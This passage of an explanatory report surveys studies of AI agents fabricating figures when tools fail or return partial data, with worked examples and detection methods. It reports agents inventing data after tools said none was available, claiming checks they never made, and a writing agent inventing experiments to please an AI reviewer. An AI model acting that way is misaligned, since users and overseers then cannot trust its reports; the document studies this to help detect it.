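However, not all of those values were believable numbers. If the tool returned "#Zx!!", repeating it as the customer's balance counted as a fabrication, and so did making up a balance of $4,182.30. The rates combine the two, although a customer would be far more likely to notice the first. The 45.3% for redacted values therefore can't be read as the rate at which the model made up plausible figures.

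The definition also includes reading missing data as zero, which is a particular danger for counts. "0 complaints" is correct if a query ran properly and no complaint matched, but false if the query returned nothing because the database was offline. If the tool returns the same empty result in both cases, the model can't tell them apart.

Sethi and colleagues found the same pattern in three more models given the same requests. Switching from the plain prompt to the one about relying on the tool raised the share of fabrications by 5.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The smaller models also fabricated more often under the plain prompt. None of the four is among the leading models of late 2026.

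They also read the standard prompts in nine software packages for building agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools repeatedly. None of the prompts explained what to do when a tool fails. CrewAI's prompt produced the highest rate of dishonest responses, 24.7%, though under a somewhat different procedure.

A short addition to the prompt reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. It required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED, and it listed the kinds of result that count as failures. When the prompt told the model to check the result but didn't give it a way to declare failure, 4.5% to 6.5% of responses were still dishonest.

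Every request in this test had an unusable result, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. Before adopting the line, a developer would need to check how often it makes a model reject good data. The line is also unlikely to help much when the tool returns real but incomplete data, since a model that hasn't noticed the gap will write OK.

### Partial data and silent ingestion

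Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied that case and eight other kinds of fault. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail partway through. Each task had another route to the answer. In one run, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the full total was $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received, but the tool had returned only half of them.

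These are some of the results, from 2,100 runs in all:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

A fabrication here is any answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value, including an ordinary mistake on good data. An honest failure is a report that the data was unavailable, or no result at all.

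The 38.3% for partial data probably understates the danger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the tool had only one row to return.

Fabrication also varied by agent, occurring in 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% with Llama 3.1 70B, 19.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. All four fabricated most often when data was partial, and even DeepSeek-V4 did so in 27.2% of those runs. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. By their measure, though, the kind of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model about 4%, so most of the variation depends on something else, such as the task.

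Half of a revenue table still gives a model rows to add up, whereas an account balance that has been cut off leaves it with nothing to report. This explains why the rate for partial data looks inconsistent with Sethi and colleagues' results, where a response cut off before the value produced the fewest fabrications of the six silent failures. Madiraju found the same contrast with invented facts, which models questioned less when they could use them in a calculation.

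To check that the data itself made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a misleading partial result, about 20% when it returned an empty one, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. They also answered correctly more often after that message (60.5%) than after the partial result (42.0%), because it prompted them to look for the data elsewhere. An agent with no other source could only have reported the failure.

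The underlying behavior has been called *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it sees it, without flagging a problem or trying again, and builds its answer on that data. A message such as "permission denied" doesn't look like data, so an agent is very unlikely to mistake it for a list of sales.

### Why retrying may not be the cure

One might expect agents to fabricate after repeated failures, when they are running out of steps and still have no answer. Kaynar and colleagues found the opposite on faults that no retry could fix:

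| Retries of a visibly failing call | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% | 1,322 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% | 84 |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% | 129 |

The agents that kept retrying were seldom correct, since the call was going to fail every time, but most of them ended up reporting the failure. They retried because they had seen an error, which was already enough to tell that they lacked the data. Their results are therefore not a reason for developers to make agents retry three times.

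The table also counts only retries of calls that visibly failed. A partial result is returned as a success, so an agent that accepts one has nothing to retry and is usually counted in the first row. That row therefore contains the most dangerous faults, whether or not retrying helps. When access was plainly denied, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, so the apparent benefit of retrying largely disappears when the kind of fault is held roughly constant.

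Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs, the agents repeated it at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps, and in this experiment a repeated call would have returned degraded data again.

Written reasoning seems to help agents notice that data is missing. When the researchers removed it, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but on partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that mistakes partial data for the full set has no reason to apply the instruction.

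### A made-up example: 100 of 2,340 claims

Suppose an insurer received 2,340 claims last year and rejected 421 of them, or 18.0%. A manager asks an agent what share the company rejected. The agent queries the claims database through a tool that returns at most 100 rows, sorted with the largest claims first. This is the result:

```
{"status": "ok", "rows": [ ...100 claims... ]}
```

The insurer examines large claims more strictly, and it rejected 31 of these 100. The agent answers that the company rejected 31% of last year's claims. It has counted correctly and divided correctly, and "ok" was accurate in the sense that the query ran. Whether the tool could have exposed the mistake depends on what else it returned:

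| Addition to the result | Effect |
|---|---|
| `"returned": 100` | Doesn't expose the mistake, because it is the number of rows the agent already has |
| `"truncated": true` | Exposes it, but not how many rows are missing |
| `"total_matching": 2340` | Exposes it and supplies the correct total |
| `"error": "ROW_LIMIT_EXCEEDED"`, with no rows | Prevents it, because the agent has nothing to count |

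A row count therefore helps only if it covers all the matching rows. Someone who knows the limit is 100 might be suspicious of a result with exactly 100 rows, but the agent may not know the limit.

The correct total isn't enough either. If the agent keeps its count of 31 and divides by 2,340, it gets 1.3%, which is further from the truth than 31%. The count and the total have to cover the same claims. If a tool returns n of N rows and k of those have the property, all that follows about the true share p is

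k/N ≤ p ≤ (k + N − n)/N

Here, p could be anything from 1.3% to 97.1%, because the agent has no data on the other 2,240 claims. Like the 20 best-matching complaints, the 100 largest claims are not a fair sample.

Returning an error instead of the rows is the bluntest of these messages but may be the safest. Sethi and colleagues suggest that tools should turn silent failures into explicit ones before the result reaches the model. They didn't test this, but the comparison between partial data and a message that the data was unavailable supports it. The error should also point to a better query. If the agent asks the database to count all claims and then all rejected claims, each query returns a single row, so the 100-row limit doesn't affect the result. The counts are 2,340 and 421, so 18.0% of claims were rejected.

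### A real number that isn't the total

The 100 in this example is grounded in the tool's output, where anyone can count the rows, so it is not an invented total in the sense used here. But the agent also assumed, without saying so, that the 100 rows were all of last year's claims, which nothing in the output supports. Google AI Mode's count of 14 subsidiaries and the average over 13 of 22 World Cups likewise assumed that the items found were the full set.

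Now suppose the query times out and the agent answers that the company rejected 574 of 1,850 claims. That is also 31%, but the agent made up both numbers. The manager gets the same percentage in both cases, but different checks would catch the error.

Searching the tool's output for the numbers in the answer would catch the invented 574 and 1,850, which appear nowhere in it, but not the 31 of 100. Kaynar and colleagues tried a similar automatic check, which rejected an answer if none of its main values appeared in any tool output and recomputed sums, counts and averages from the rows the agent had received. Together with a second model that stepped in after errors, the check lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.4% overall. On partial data, where recomputing a total from half the rows gives the same wrong total, the rate was 40.7% with the check and 38.3% without it.

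Asking again is also better at exposing invented numbers, which may change from one run to the next, as ChatGPT Auto's did. But the truncated query returns the same 100 claims every time, so the agent will keep answering 31%, and the manager may take the repeated answer as confirmation.

The truncated answer is easier to repair once someone notices the problem. The query and its 100 rows are in the log, so a developer can see the limit, remove it and run the query again. Nothing in the log explains the 1,850. If the agent has already used that number in further calculations, as agents have in some research and finance tasks, someone has to find and redo each of them.

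## Research and finance tasks where correct formulas were run on made-up data

The insurer's agent worked with claims from a database. In research and finance tasks, agents sometimes type the data into a program themselves, and the program does the arithmetic correctly even if they made the data up. The code that correctly counted GE Aerospace's subsidiaries instead read the rows from the filing.

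### A meta-analysis with reconstructed means

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a model and agent software on 100 research tasks based on published papers. In each of the 800 runs, the agent had to form a hypothesis, test it, write a paper and review its own work without human help.

One agent using the model MiniMax M3 carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier trials. It needed the average weight gain in each group of animals, but one paper gave these figures in tables stored as images. The tool that fetched the paper replied that it couldn't read them and added, "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers."

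The agent put numbers into its script anyway. Comments in the code describe reconstructing the group averages from fragments of the paper's text and an assumed gain of about 2,800 g in the control group. They also mention a reported control gain of about 3,110 g over 42 days. (The weights fit broiler chickens, and the trials apparently compared doses of a feed ingredient.)

The agent then reported an effect of +0.29 at a dose of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to +0.94. At 15% it reported a "significantly negative" effect of −2.55, with a p-value of 0.047.

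### What the confidence interval leaves out

These effects are values of Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (treated mean − control mean) / s, where J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

Here s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and J is a small correction for small samples. The sampling variance of g is approximately

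v = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + g² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

Inverse-variance pooling gives each trial a weight w = 1/v, so that larger trials count for more:

pooled g = Σ(w × g) / Σw, with a 95% interval of ± 1.96 / √Σw

The interval describes how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the trials on new animals. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that someone made up a mean.

Suppose a trial has 30 birds in each group, a standard deviation of 250 g and an average gain of 2,950 g in the treated group, but the control group's gain is missing. The two control figures in the agent's comments would give these results:

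| Control gain used | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 g | +0.59 | +0.08 to +1.11 |
| 3,110 g | −0.63 | −1.15 to −0.11 |

Both results are statistically significant, but in opposite directions. The intervals are almost equally wide, and neither includes the other's estimate. Using 300 birds per group would shrink the margin from ±0.52 to about ±0.16 without adding any information about the control group.

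Pooling reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If this were one of four equally weighted trials, switching between the two control figures would move the pooled effect by 0.31, which is more than the pooled interval's margin of 0.26. Many researchers use a pooling method that widens the interval when trials disagree, but believable made-up values may agree well with the real ones and so not widen it.

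Filling in a missing number can be legitimate. If a paper gives the standard error of a mean and the group size n, a researcher can multiply the standard error by √n to get the standard deviation, and anyone can trace the result to the paper. An assumed control gain has no such source, so the agent should at least have tried several plausible values and reported how much the answer changed.

Automated meta-analysis can work when the inputs are real. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that extracts the statistics from each study. The system's pooled effect came within 0.12 of a published human result on the same scale. This match doesn't prove that every input was right, because errors can cancel out in a pooled average, as they can in a percentage.

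### How often agents made up results

Fei and colleagues treat the meta-analysis as a borderline case because some groups had real reported values, the agent labeled the step a reconstruction, and at one point it refused to fabricate data. But they conclude that the main finding, about how the effect changed with dose, still rested on made-up data. The label also helps only readers who open the script, and few people who read a paper's results do.

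They call this kind of failure "empirically rare", but its rate is high for someone who plans to use the results. A model judge with access to each run's code, logs and data found fabricated results in 125 of the 800 runs (15.6%) and less clear-cut cases in another 30. Fabrication ranked 34th of the 45 kinds of failure they defined, far behind overclaiming, which the judge found in 78.1% of runs.

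The category includes all kinds of made-up metrics, tables and charts, so the rate for correct formulas run on made-up inputs is presumably lower. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), but there is no separate agreement figure for this category.

The rate of fabricated results depended heavily on the model. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5, 19 for MiniMax M3 and 36 for Qwen3.7 Max. By contrast, each of the eight systems drew conclusions that its methods didn't support in 72 to 81 of its 100 runs. Better models may therefore invent less data without becoming much more careful about their conclusions.

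### Sample sizes and screening counts

Another agent in the same study, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, analyzed two historical texts about heredity. It wrote that, as a robustness check, it had cataloged 30 notes about environment in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other. Its code contained no such catalog, only 10 and 11 features that the agent had scored itself. These invented totals made the analysis look independently checked. An automated grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

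A count can also be real but misleading. One agent collected 8,729 papers for a literature review and reported that 4% qualified for inclusion. Only 3,979 of them had an abstract, and many of the others were irrelevant. Dividing the included papers by 3,979 instead would give about 9%. We can't learn much about the research field from either percentage, because the denominator depends on how many irrelevant papers the search collected.

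Too little real data can also give spurious precision. An agent comparing companies' environmental and social ratings had 17 ratings, covering five companies. It reported correlations of exactly 1 or −1 between rating agencies that had only two companies in common. These correlations are meaningless because a straight line fits any two points. The agent also resampled the five companies to produce a 95% interval from 7.0 to 13.3 for how much ratings of the same company varied. Only 126 different resamples of five companies are possible, and none adds information about any other company.

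### Made-up figures in bankers' documents

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, which took people an average of five hours each. In one task, an agent using GPT-5.4 had to compare several drugs, including eblasakimab from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals, and cite the trials and sources.

The agent noted that it needed a firmer source for eblasakimab than memory alone. It searched for the company's filings, and the tool correctly reported that it had none. The agent then typed specific clinical-trial results into the script that built the presentation. Lau and colleagues describe these figures as fabricated and unverified, so some may match real results, but none had the source that the task required.

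This table contains no calculation, so it becomes a structural hallucination only when someone calculates with its figures, for example to value the drug. Other made-up numbers in the same tests, such as offer prices and estimated merger savings, were already inputs to calculations.

One made-up input can reverse the conclusion of a merger analysis. Suppose a buyer earns $500 million and has 100 million shares, or $5.00 per share. It issues 10 million new shares to buy a company that earns $40 million. The combined company earns $540 million on 110 million shares, or $4.91 per share, so the deal lowers earnings per share. If an agent adds $30 million of made-up after-tax savings, the figure becomes $5.18 and the deal appears to raise earnings per share.

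Lau and colleagues attribute 13% of the GPT-5.4 agent's failures to fabrication. They had one model find the earliest step in each failing run where the agent clearly went wrong, and another assign that step to a category. The 13% is therefore a share of classified failures and doesn't measure what share of tasks or figures contained fabrication. If an agent wrote a faulty formula and later invented an offer price, the run would count only as a coding failure.

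The share ranged from 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 25.3% for Claude Opus 4.5. It also varied by type of work, from 11.3% for financial modeling to 36.0% for market analysis and investor relations, though that last category had only three tasks.

### Reports that imitate research

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in about 1,000 such reports into 14 categories. The largest, at 18.95% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", which means inventing plausible methods, data or case studies that imitate scholarly rigor. The name suggests an intention to deceive, which the reports alone can't establish.

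Kimi K2 wrote that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues think this figure was probably fabricated, because a private investor's returns are generally not public. Compounded correctly over 20 years, 30.2% a year gives 196-fold growth, compared with 38-fold at 20% a year.

A report on tablet computers stated that it covered more than 25 devices, but its specification tables listed only 14. In another report, an agent wrote that it had cross-verified all its references, although several links did not work. Like ChatGPT Auto's remark about direct counting, the agent's claim describes a check that the evidence contradicts.

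Some of the tasks made fabrication likely. One called for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that can only search the web can't conduct. Another required a statistical review of 20 years of papers on corrosion inhibitors. Perplexity's agent couldn't get the data from the publication databases, but it kept to its outline and filled the sections with material it made up.

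Requests from a reviewer can also lead a model to invent results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent that often invented experiments after an AI reviewer asked for more of them, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data worked only when it also had enough of the real results.

The fabrication rates in these studies have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly:

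| Study | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 15.6% | Runs with fabricated results |
| Fei and colleagues | 1.0% | All 12,712 failures recorded in those runs |
| Lau and colleagues | 13% | The GPT-5.4 agent's classified failures, by first clear mistake |
| Zhang and colleagues | 18.95% | All failures recorded in deep research reports |

The first two rows describe the same 125 runs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a much higher figure from the MLR-Bench benchmark, where coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the inspected cases. That figure includes results that were invalid for reasons other than fabrication.

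### What a reader could have checked

Readers can make some checks with only the finished report. Counting the rows in the tablet report's tables would have taken about a minute. In the meta-analysis, the pooling formula above gives an interval centered on the estimate, which was 0.29, but the midpoint of −0.07 and +0.94 is 0.435. The agent may have used another method, so this mismatch is a reason to ask for the script, not proof of an error.

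With the script, a reader could search the comments for words such as "assume", "approximately" and "reconstruct". This takes a few minutes and would have exposed the made-up control gain. The search works only if the agent left honest comments, so the reader could also look for numbers typed directly into the code. In a spreadsheet, the reader could check whether the important cells contain formulas. The GPT-5.4 agent did one merger calculation in Python and pasted in only the results, so a banker couldn't trace them or change an assumption.

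The most useful document is the extraction table, which should list every number taken from a study and its exact location. A meta-analysis of ten trials with three groups each needs 90 numbers: a mean, a standard deviation and a group size for each group. At two minutes per number, checking all 90 would take three hours. If 18 of them were made up, checking ten at random would take 20 minutes and have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. It makes sense to start with the trials with the most weight. The agent's tool couldn't read some tables because they were images, but a person could have read them.

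A real citation can accompany a made-up value, so the number itself has to be checked. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports that early versions of an earth-science system invented lookup tables and cited real datasets as their sources. The system also gave an inland city's distance from the coast as about 392 kilometers, which was roughly right but wasn't in the supplied data.

*PARIS* (2026), a system for writing literature reviews, checks that the reported screening counts match its log of decisions about each paper. Such a check would catch a made-up count, as long as software recorded the decisions as they happened and the agent didn't write the log afterwards.

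Fei and colleagues found that the agent's files contained evidence of most failures. An automated judge that read only the transcript in one pass found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had identified, while one that could open the files and run code found 80.7%. The second judge also had more detailed instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole gain. People still need to confirm what automated judges flag. In *YouRA* (2026), human reviewers upheld 64 of 85 automated flags for faked experimental results, so about a quarter were false alarms.

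## Measuring invented inputs separately from arithmetic errors

The studies of research and banking agents counted runs or failures that involved fabrication, not the share of numbers that were made up. Most benchmarks report only the share of final answers that match an answer key. By that measure, 15.3% (from two invented inputs) and 19.3% (from an arithmetic slip) are equally wrong, and 57 of 300 gets full marks.

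### Four figures instead of one

A grader can separate these faults in four steps:

1. List every input in the answer, meaning every number the model didn't calculate from other numbers in it. Leave out constants such as the 100 in a percentage, since they would raise the share of grounded inputs.
2. Look for the source of each input and mark it as grounded or not.
3. Redo the calculation from the stated inputs, even the invented ones, and check whether the model's result follows from them.
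4. Compare the final answer with the correct one, and record any abstention.

Measuring the inputs and the arithmetic separately gives four figures: the share of inputs that are grounded, arithmetic accuracy given the stated inputs, final accuracy, and the abstention rate. The first two cover only answers that contain a calculation, and the last two cover all questions.

Suppose ten chatbots have to say what share of the archive's 268 letters mention illness. The correct answer is 51/268, or 19.0%. Chatbots A to E get the catalogue, which gives the number of letters and each letter's subjects, and F to J get no documents. All ten are told to use only what the historian supplies, so a number remembered from training doesn't count as grounded.

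| Chatbot | Catalogue? | Answer | Inputs grounded | Arithmetic | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 51/268 = 19.0% | 2 of 2 | Right | Right |
| B | Yes | 51/268 = 19.3% | 2 of 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | Yes | 49/268 = 18.3%, with a list of the 49 letters | 2 of 2 | Right | Wrong |
| D | Yes | 51/300 = 17.0% | 1 of 2 | Right | Wrong |
| E | Yes | Declines because the catalogue is too long | – | – | Abstained |
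| F | No | 63/412 = 15.3% | 0 of 2 | Right | Wrong |
| G | No | 57/300 = 19.0% | 0 of 2 | Right | Right |
| H | No | 63/412 = 16.3% | 0 of 2 | Wrong | Wrong |
| I | No | Asks for the catalogue | – | – | Abstained |
| J | No | 40/412 = 9.7% | 0 of 2 | Right | Wrong |

C's count of 49 is false, but it is grounded because the historian can find each of the 49 letters in the catalogue. These are the four figures:

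| | With catalogue | Without catalogue | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs grounded | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Arithmetic right, given the stated inputs | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Final answer right | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Abstained | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 10 (20%) |

The two groups differ only in the first row. A benchmark that reported only accuracy, arithmetic and abstentions would show no difference between chatbots that had read the catalogue and those that had no catalogue.

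Fixing the inputs would help more here than fixing the arithmetic. A calculator would raise the number of right answers from two to three, because it would correct B but not H, whose inputs would still be invented. Supplying the right inputs to every chatbot that answered would raise the number to six, even if B and H still divided badly.

Abstentions need separate rates for questions the documents can answer and questions they can't. Response I was right to ask for the catalogue, while response E declined a question it could have answered. Subtracting points for wrong final answers, as OpenAI proposes, would discourage guessing but still reward response G. A grader who wants one strict score could count only right answers whose inputs are all grounded, in which case only response A would count.

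The share of grounded inputs can be high even when the answers are bad. If the model made up one of a calculation's 20 inputs, the share is 95%, but the result may still be useless. Reporting how many answers contain at least one invented input therefore helps. Here, five of the eight do.

Some answers, such as "about 19%", give no inputs. The grader can count these separately or require the count and the total in the same reply. Asking for the two numbers afterwards is riskier, because the model may make up a pair that fits the percentage it already gave. A real test also needs far more than ten answers. Even if none of 100 answers contained an invented total, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

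### What existing error categories miss

Several tests of financial reasoning already separate input errors from arithmetic errors. *FinAuditing* (2025) requires a model to give both the value it extracted from a filing and the value it calculated, then reports extraction errors and calculation errors alongside accuracy. Each answer gets only one label, and a calculation error counts only if the extracted value is correct, so H's slip would go unrecorded because its inputs were invented. The scheme would also group C's miscount with F's inventions, because it checks whether the extracted value is correct but not where it came from. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) likewise separates wrong extracted numbers from wrong calculations.

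Among the categories in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), "fabricated data" is the closest to an invented input. Its example is a closing price of 18.40 that appears nowhere in the available data.

Arithmetic mistakes can be a small share of models' errors. *FinMMDocR* (2025), which tests models on financial documents with images, analyzed 100 errors and found that only five were arithmetic. The most common error was misunderstanding the document.

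A tester can also measure the two abilities in separate experiments. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes such experiments on an old, small model from the French company Mistral. The model got 29% right when asked to calculate figures such as profit margins and yearly changes. When asked for the current prices of ten stocks without any data, it was off by 210% on average, and none of its answers came within 5%. Python did the calculations perfectly, and a live price quote brought the error on prices to zero, but neither remedy would have fixed the other problem.

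### Asking again

A user without an answer key can still ask the same question several times. The best-known version of this test comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They then measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups:

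semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and 0.50 if four out of five agree. ChatGPT Auto's three different totals for GE Aerospace would give ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers.

Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, so the models lacked the source material, as the historian's chatbot lacked the catalogue. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one 79% of the time, where 50% is chance. When entropy was computed from the exact wording instead, the figure was 69%.

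The test is designed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily with the random choices made in sampling. They acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. An invented total could be consistently wrong if it is a remembered figure from the wrong year or one of the stock values that some models return after losing count.

Errors that stay the same across repeated runs are common enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one small Llama model's hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that kept the same meaning every time were wrong.

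*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and possible successors on seven sets of tasks. Among questions that produced hallucinations, the sampled answers were all grouped as having the same meaning in 39% of cases on the best set and 99% on the worst, which consisted of financial summaries. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases, as it would be for a reliable answer. With GPT-5.4, it did no better than chance at detecting hallucinations on four of the seven sets.

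Ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49 on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4, where chance is 0.50. The grouping method used in this test may partly explain the low score. It compares embeddings, and two summaries that differ in a single figure can have very similar embeddings, so the software may group them together. A variant that measures degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups scored 0.75. Anyone testing totals can avoid the problem by comparing the numbers directly.

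Pawar and colleagues also used the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens. Their simplest score of this kind, TopK, beat ordinary semantic entropy on all seven sets with GPT-5.4. On reading handwritten checks, the task closest to extracting a number, TopK scored 0.81 against 0.50. But it also misses errors that a model makes confidently. When all the answers to a question agreed, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the set, looked more certain than a typical correct answer. Many chatbot users also can't see token probabilities.

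A user who only repeats the original question can miss an invented total, even when the total changes between runs. Suppose three runs give 57/300, 78/412 and 48/250. All three round to 19%, so the percentage looks stable although the model used a different archive size each time. Comparing the totals as well as the percentages would reveal the change.

Different totals across runs don't prove that the model invented them either. A model that has the catalogue might miscount the letters as 49, 51 and 52 in three runs. Agreement between runs is also uninformative if the developer has set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. The model then always picks the likeliest token, so it will usually repeat the same total whether or not that total is real.

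Rewording the question is a stronger test than repeating it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. If a new wording adds no information but produces the right total, the model probably had access to the number all along. If the archive's size is nowhere in the prompt or in what the model learned, only luck can produce it. (Confusingly, the paper uses "confabulation" for answers that are wrong in every wording, which can include the stable errors that Farquhar and colleagues exclude.)

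Another option is to ask several different models, as *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes, because an error that one model makes consistently is less likely to appear in the others. The models could still all give the same popular round number or copy from the same outdated web page.

### Changing the collection

Deleting ten items from a list to see whether the total falls by ten is an example of metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the technique helps when nobody knows the correct output, because the tester compares the outputs for related inputs.

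Some published tests are similar to this one. Dai and Fan varied the length of their strings of letters. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) catalogues tests, including one that deletes a paragraph and checks that the corresponding part of the output disappears. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes changing the values in a database to test whether a model answers from the data or from memory. Using deletions to find invented totals in ordinary documents is a proposal that builds on these tests.

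The user should delete the items without telling the model and ask again in a new conversation. If the conversation shows that ten letters were removed, the model can subtract ten from an invented 412 and answer 402, which looks the same as a real recount.

The test can also wrongly flag a total as invented. If the archive's total of 268 letters appears on the catalogue's first page, a model may copy that number and give the same answer after the deletion. Changing the number on the first page as well, and checking whether the answer changes to match, would show that the total came from there rather than from the list.

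None of this works for the historian whose chatbot has no documents, because there is nothing to delete. The historian can instead ask about parts of the archive. Suppose that, in separate conversations, the chatbot gives a count of 412 for all the letters, 180 for those from before 1850, and 150 for those from 1850 onwards. The parts add up to 330, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

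*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) uses a check of this kind on models' estimates for census areas, where the figures for small areas should add up to the figure for the larger area that contains them. The check flags answers where the two differ by more than 10%, and it doesn't require official figures. Some mismatch is noise, because models return different numbers when asked the same thing twice, and the researchers ran simulations to find out how much. A user can reduce the noise by averaging several answers to each question before adding the averages.

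Passing this check is weak evidence that the numbers are real. If the chatbot had answered 230 and 182, the parts would have added up to 412, but all three numbers would still have been invented. Invented numbers are more likely to pass when the whole and the parts are requested in one conversation, because the model can generate parts that fit the whole.

### Tracing a number to its source

Finding a number in a document or a log is better evidence than either test, because it applies to both stable and changing totals. However, the grader has to check that the source gives the number for the same thing, which a text search alone can't do. For example, if a catalogue numbers its letters from 1 to 268, a search for an invented total of 150 letters would match the entry for the 150th letter.

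A correct count may also appear nowhere in the source. The catalogue lists each letter's subjects but doesn't state that 51 letters mention illness, so the grader needs the model's list of those letters or has to count them again.

The main obstacle is finding out where the model got its inputs. A developer can usually read the log of an agent's searches and database queries, but a chatbot user, like Law in his test of GE Aerospace's filing, often gets only the answer and perhaps some links. A user who has the document can ask the model for the page and sentence that give the total. The model might make those up too, but the user can check them in seconds.

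### RIKER, where the facts come before the documents

Tracing is easiest when testers create the documents themselves. RIKER, a method from the company Kamiwaza AI, starts with a database of fictional landlords, tenants and sales agents. Software puts these facts into templates to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database is the answer key, so testers know what the documents contain and what they leave out.

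Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used RIKER to test 35 open-weight models on 172 billion tokens. Some questions are about things absent from the documents, such as a person who appears in none of them or the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The correct response is that the information isn't there, and Roig counts any other answer as a fabrication.

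With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated 1.19% of its answers to these questions, and the median model about 25%. Longer prompts made most models worse. The lowest rate was 3.19% at 128,000 tokens, a length only 26 of the models could take, and 10.25% at 200,000 tokens, which only 11 could take. These rates are for the temperature at which each model fabricated least, so ordinary users would probably get higher ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Roig tested none of the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

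Reading well and declining to invent turned out to be largely separate abilities. These two models did about equally well on questions whose answers were in a single document:

| Model | Right when the answer was in a document | Fabricated when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

A benchmark with only answerable questions would rate them as nearly equal.

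RIKER also includes counting questions, such as how many leases a certain landlord has, but Roig leaves them out of the hallucination rates. Like questions that ask for sums, comparisons or lists, they draw on several documents. This group made up about 40% of the questions in the paper that introduced RIKER, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026). Roig argues there that a wrong answer to one could come from missing a document, calculating badly or losing track, and that such errors are "not hallucination in any useful sense".

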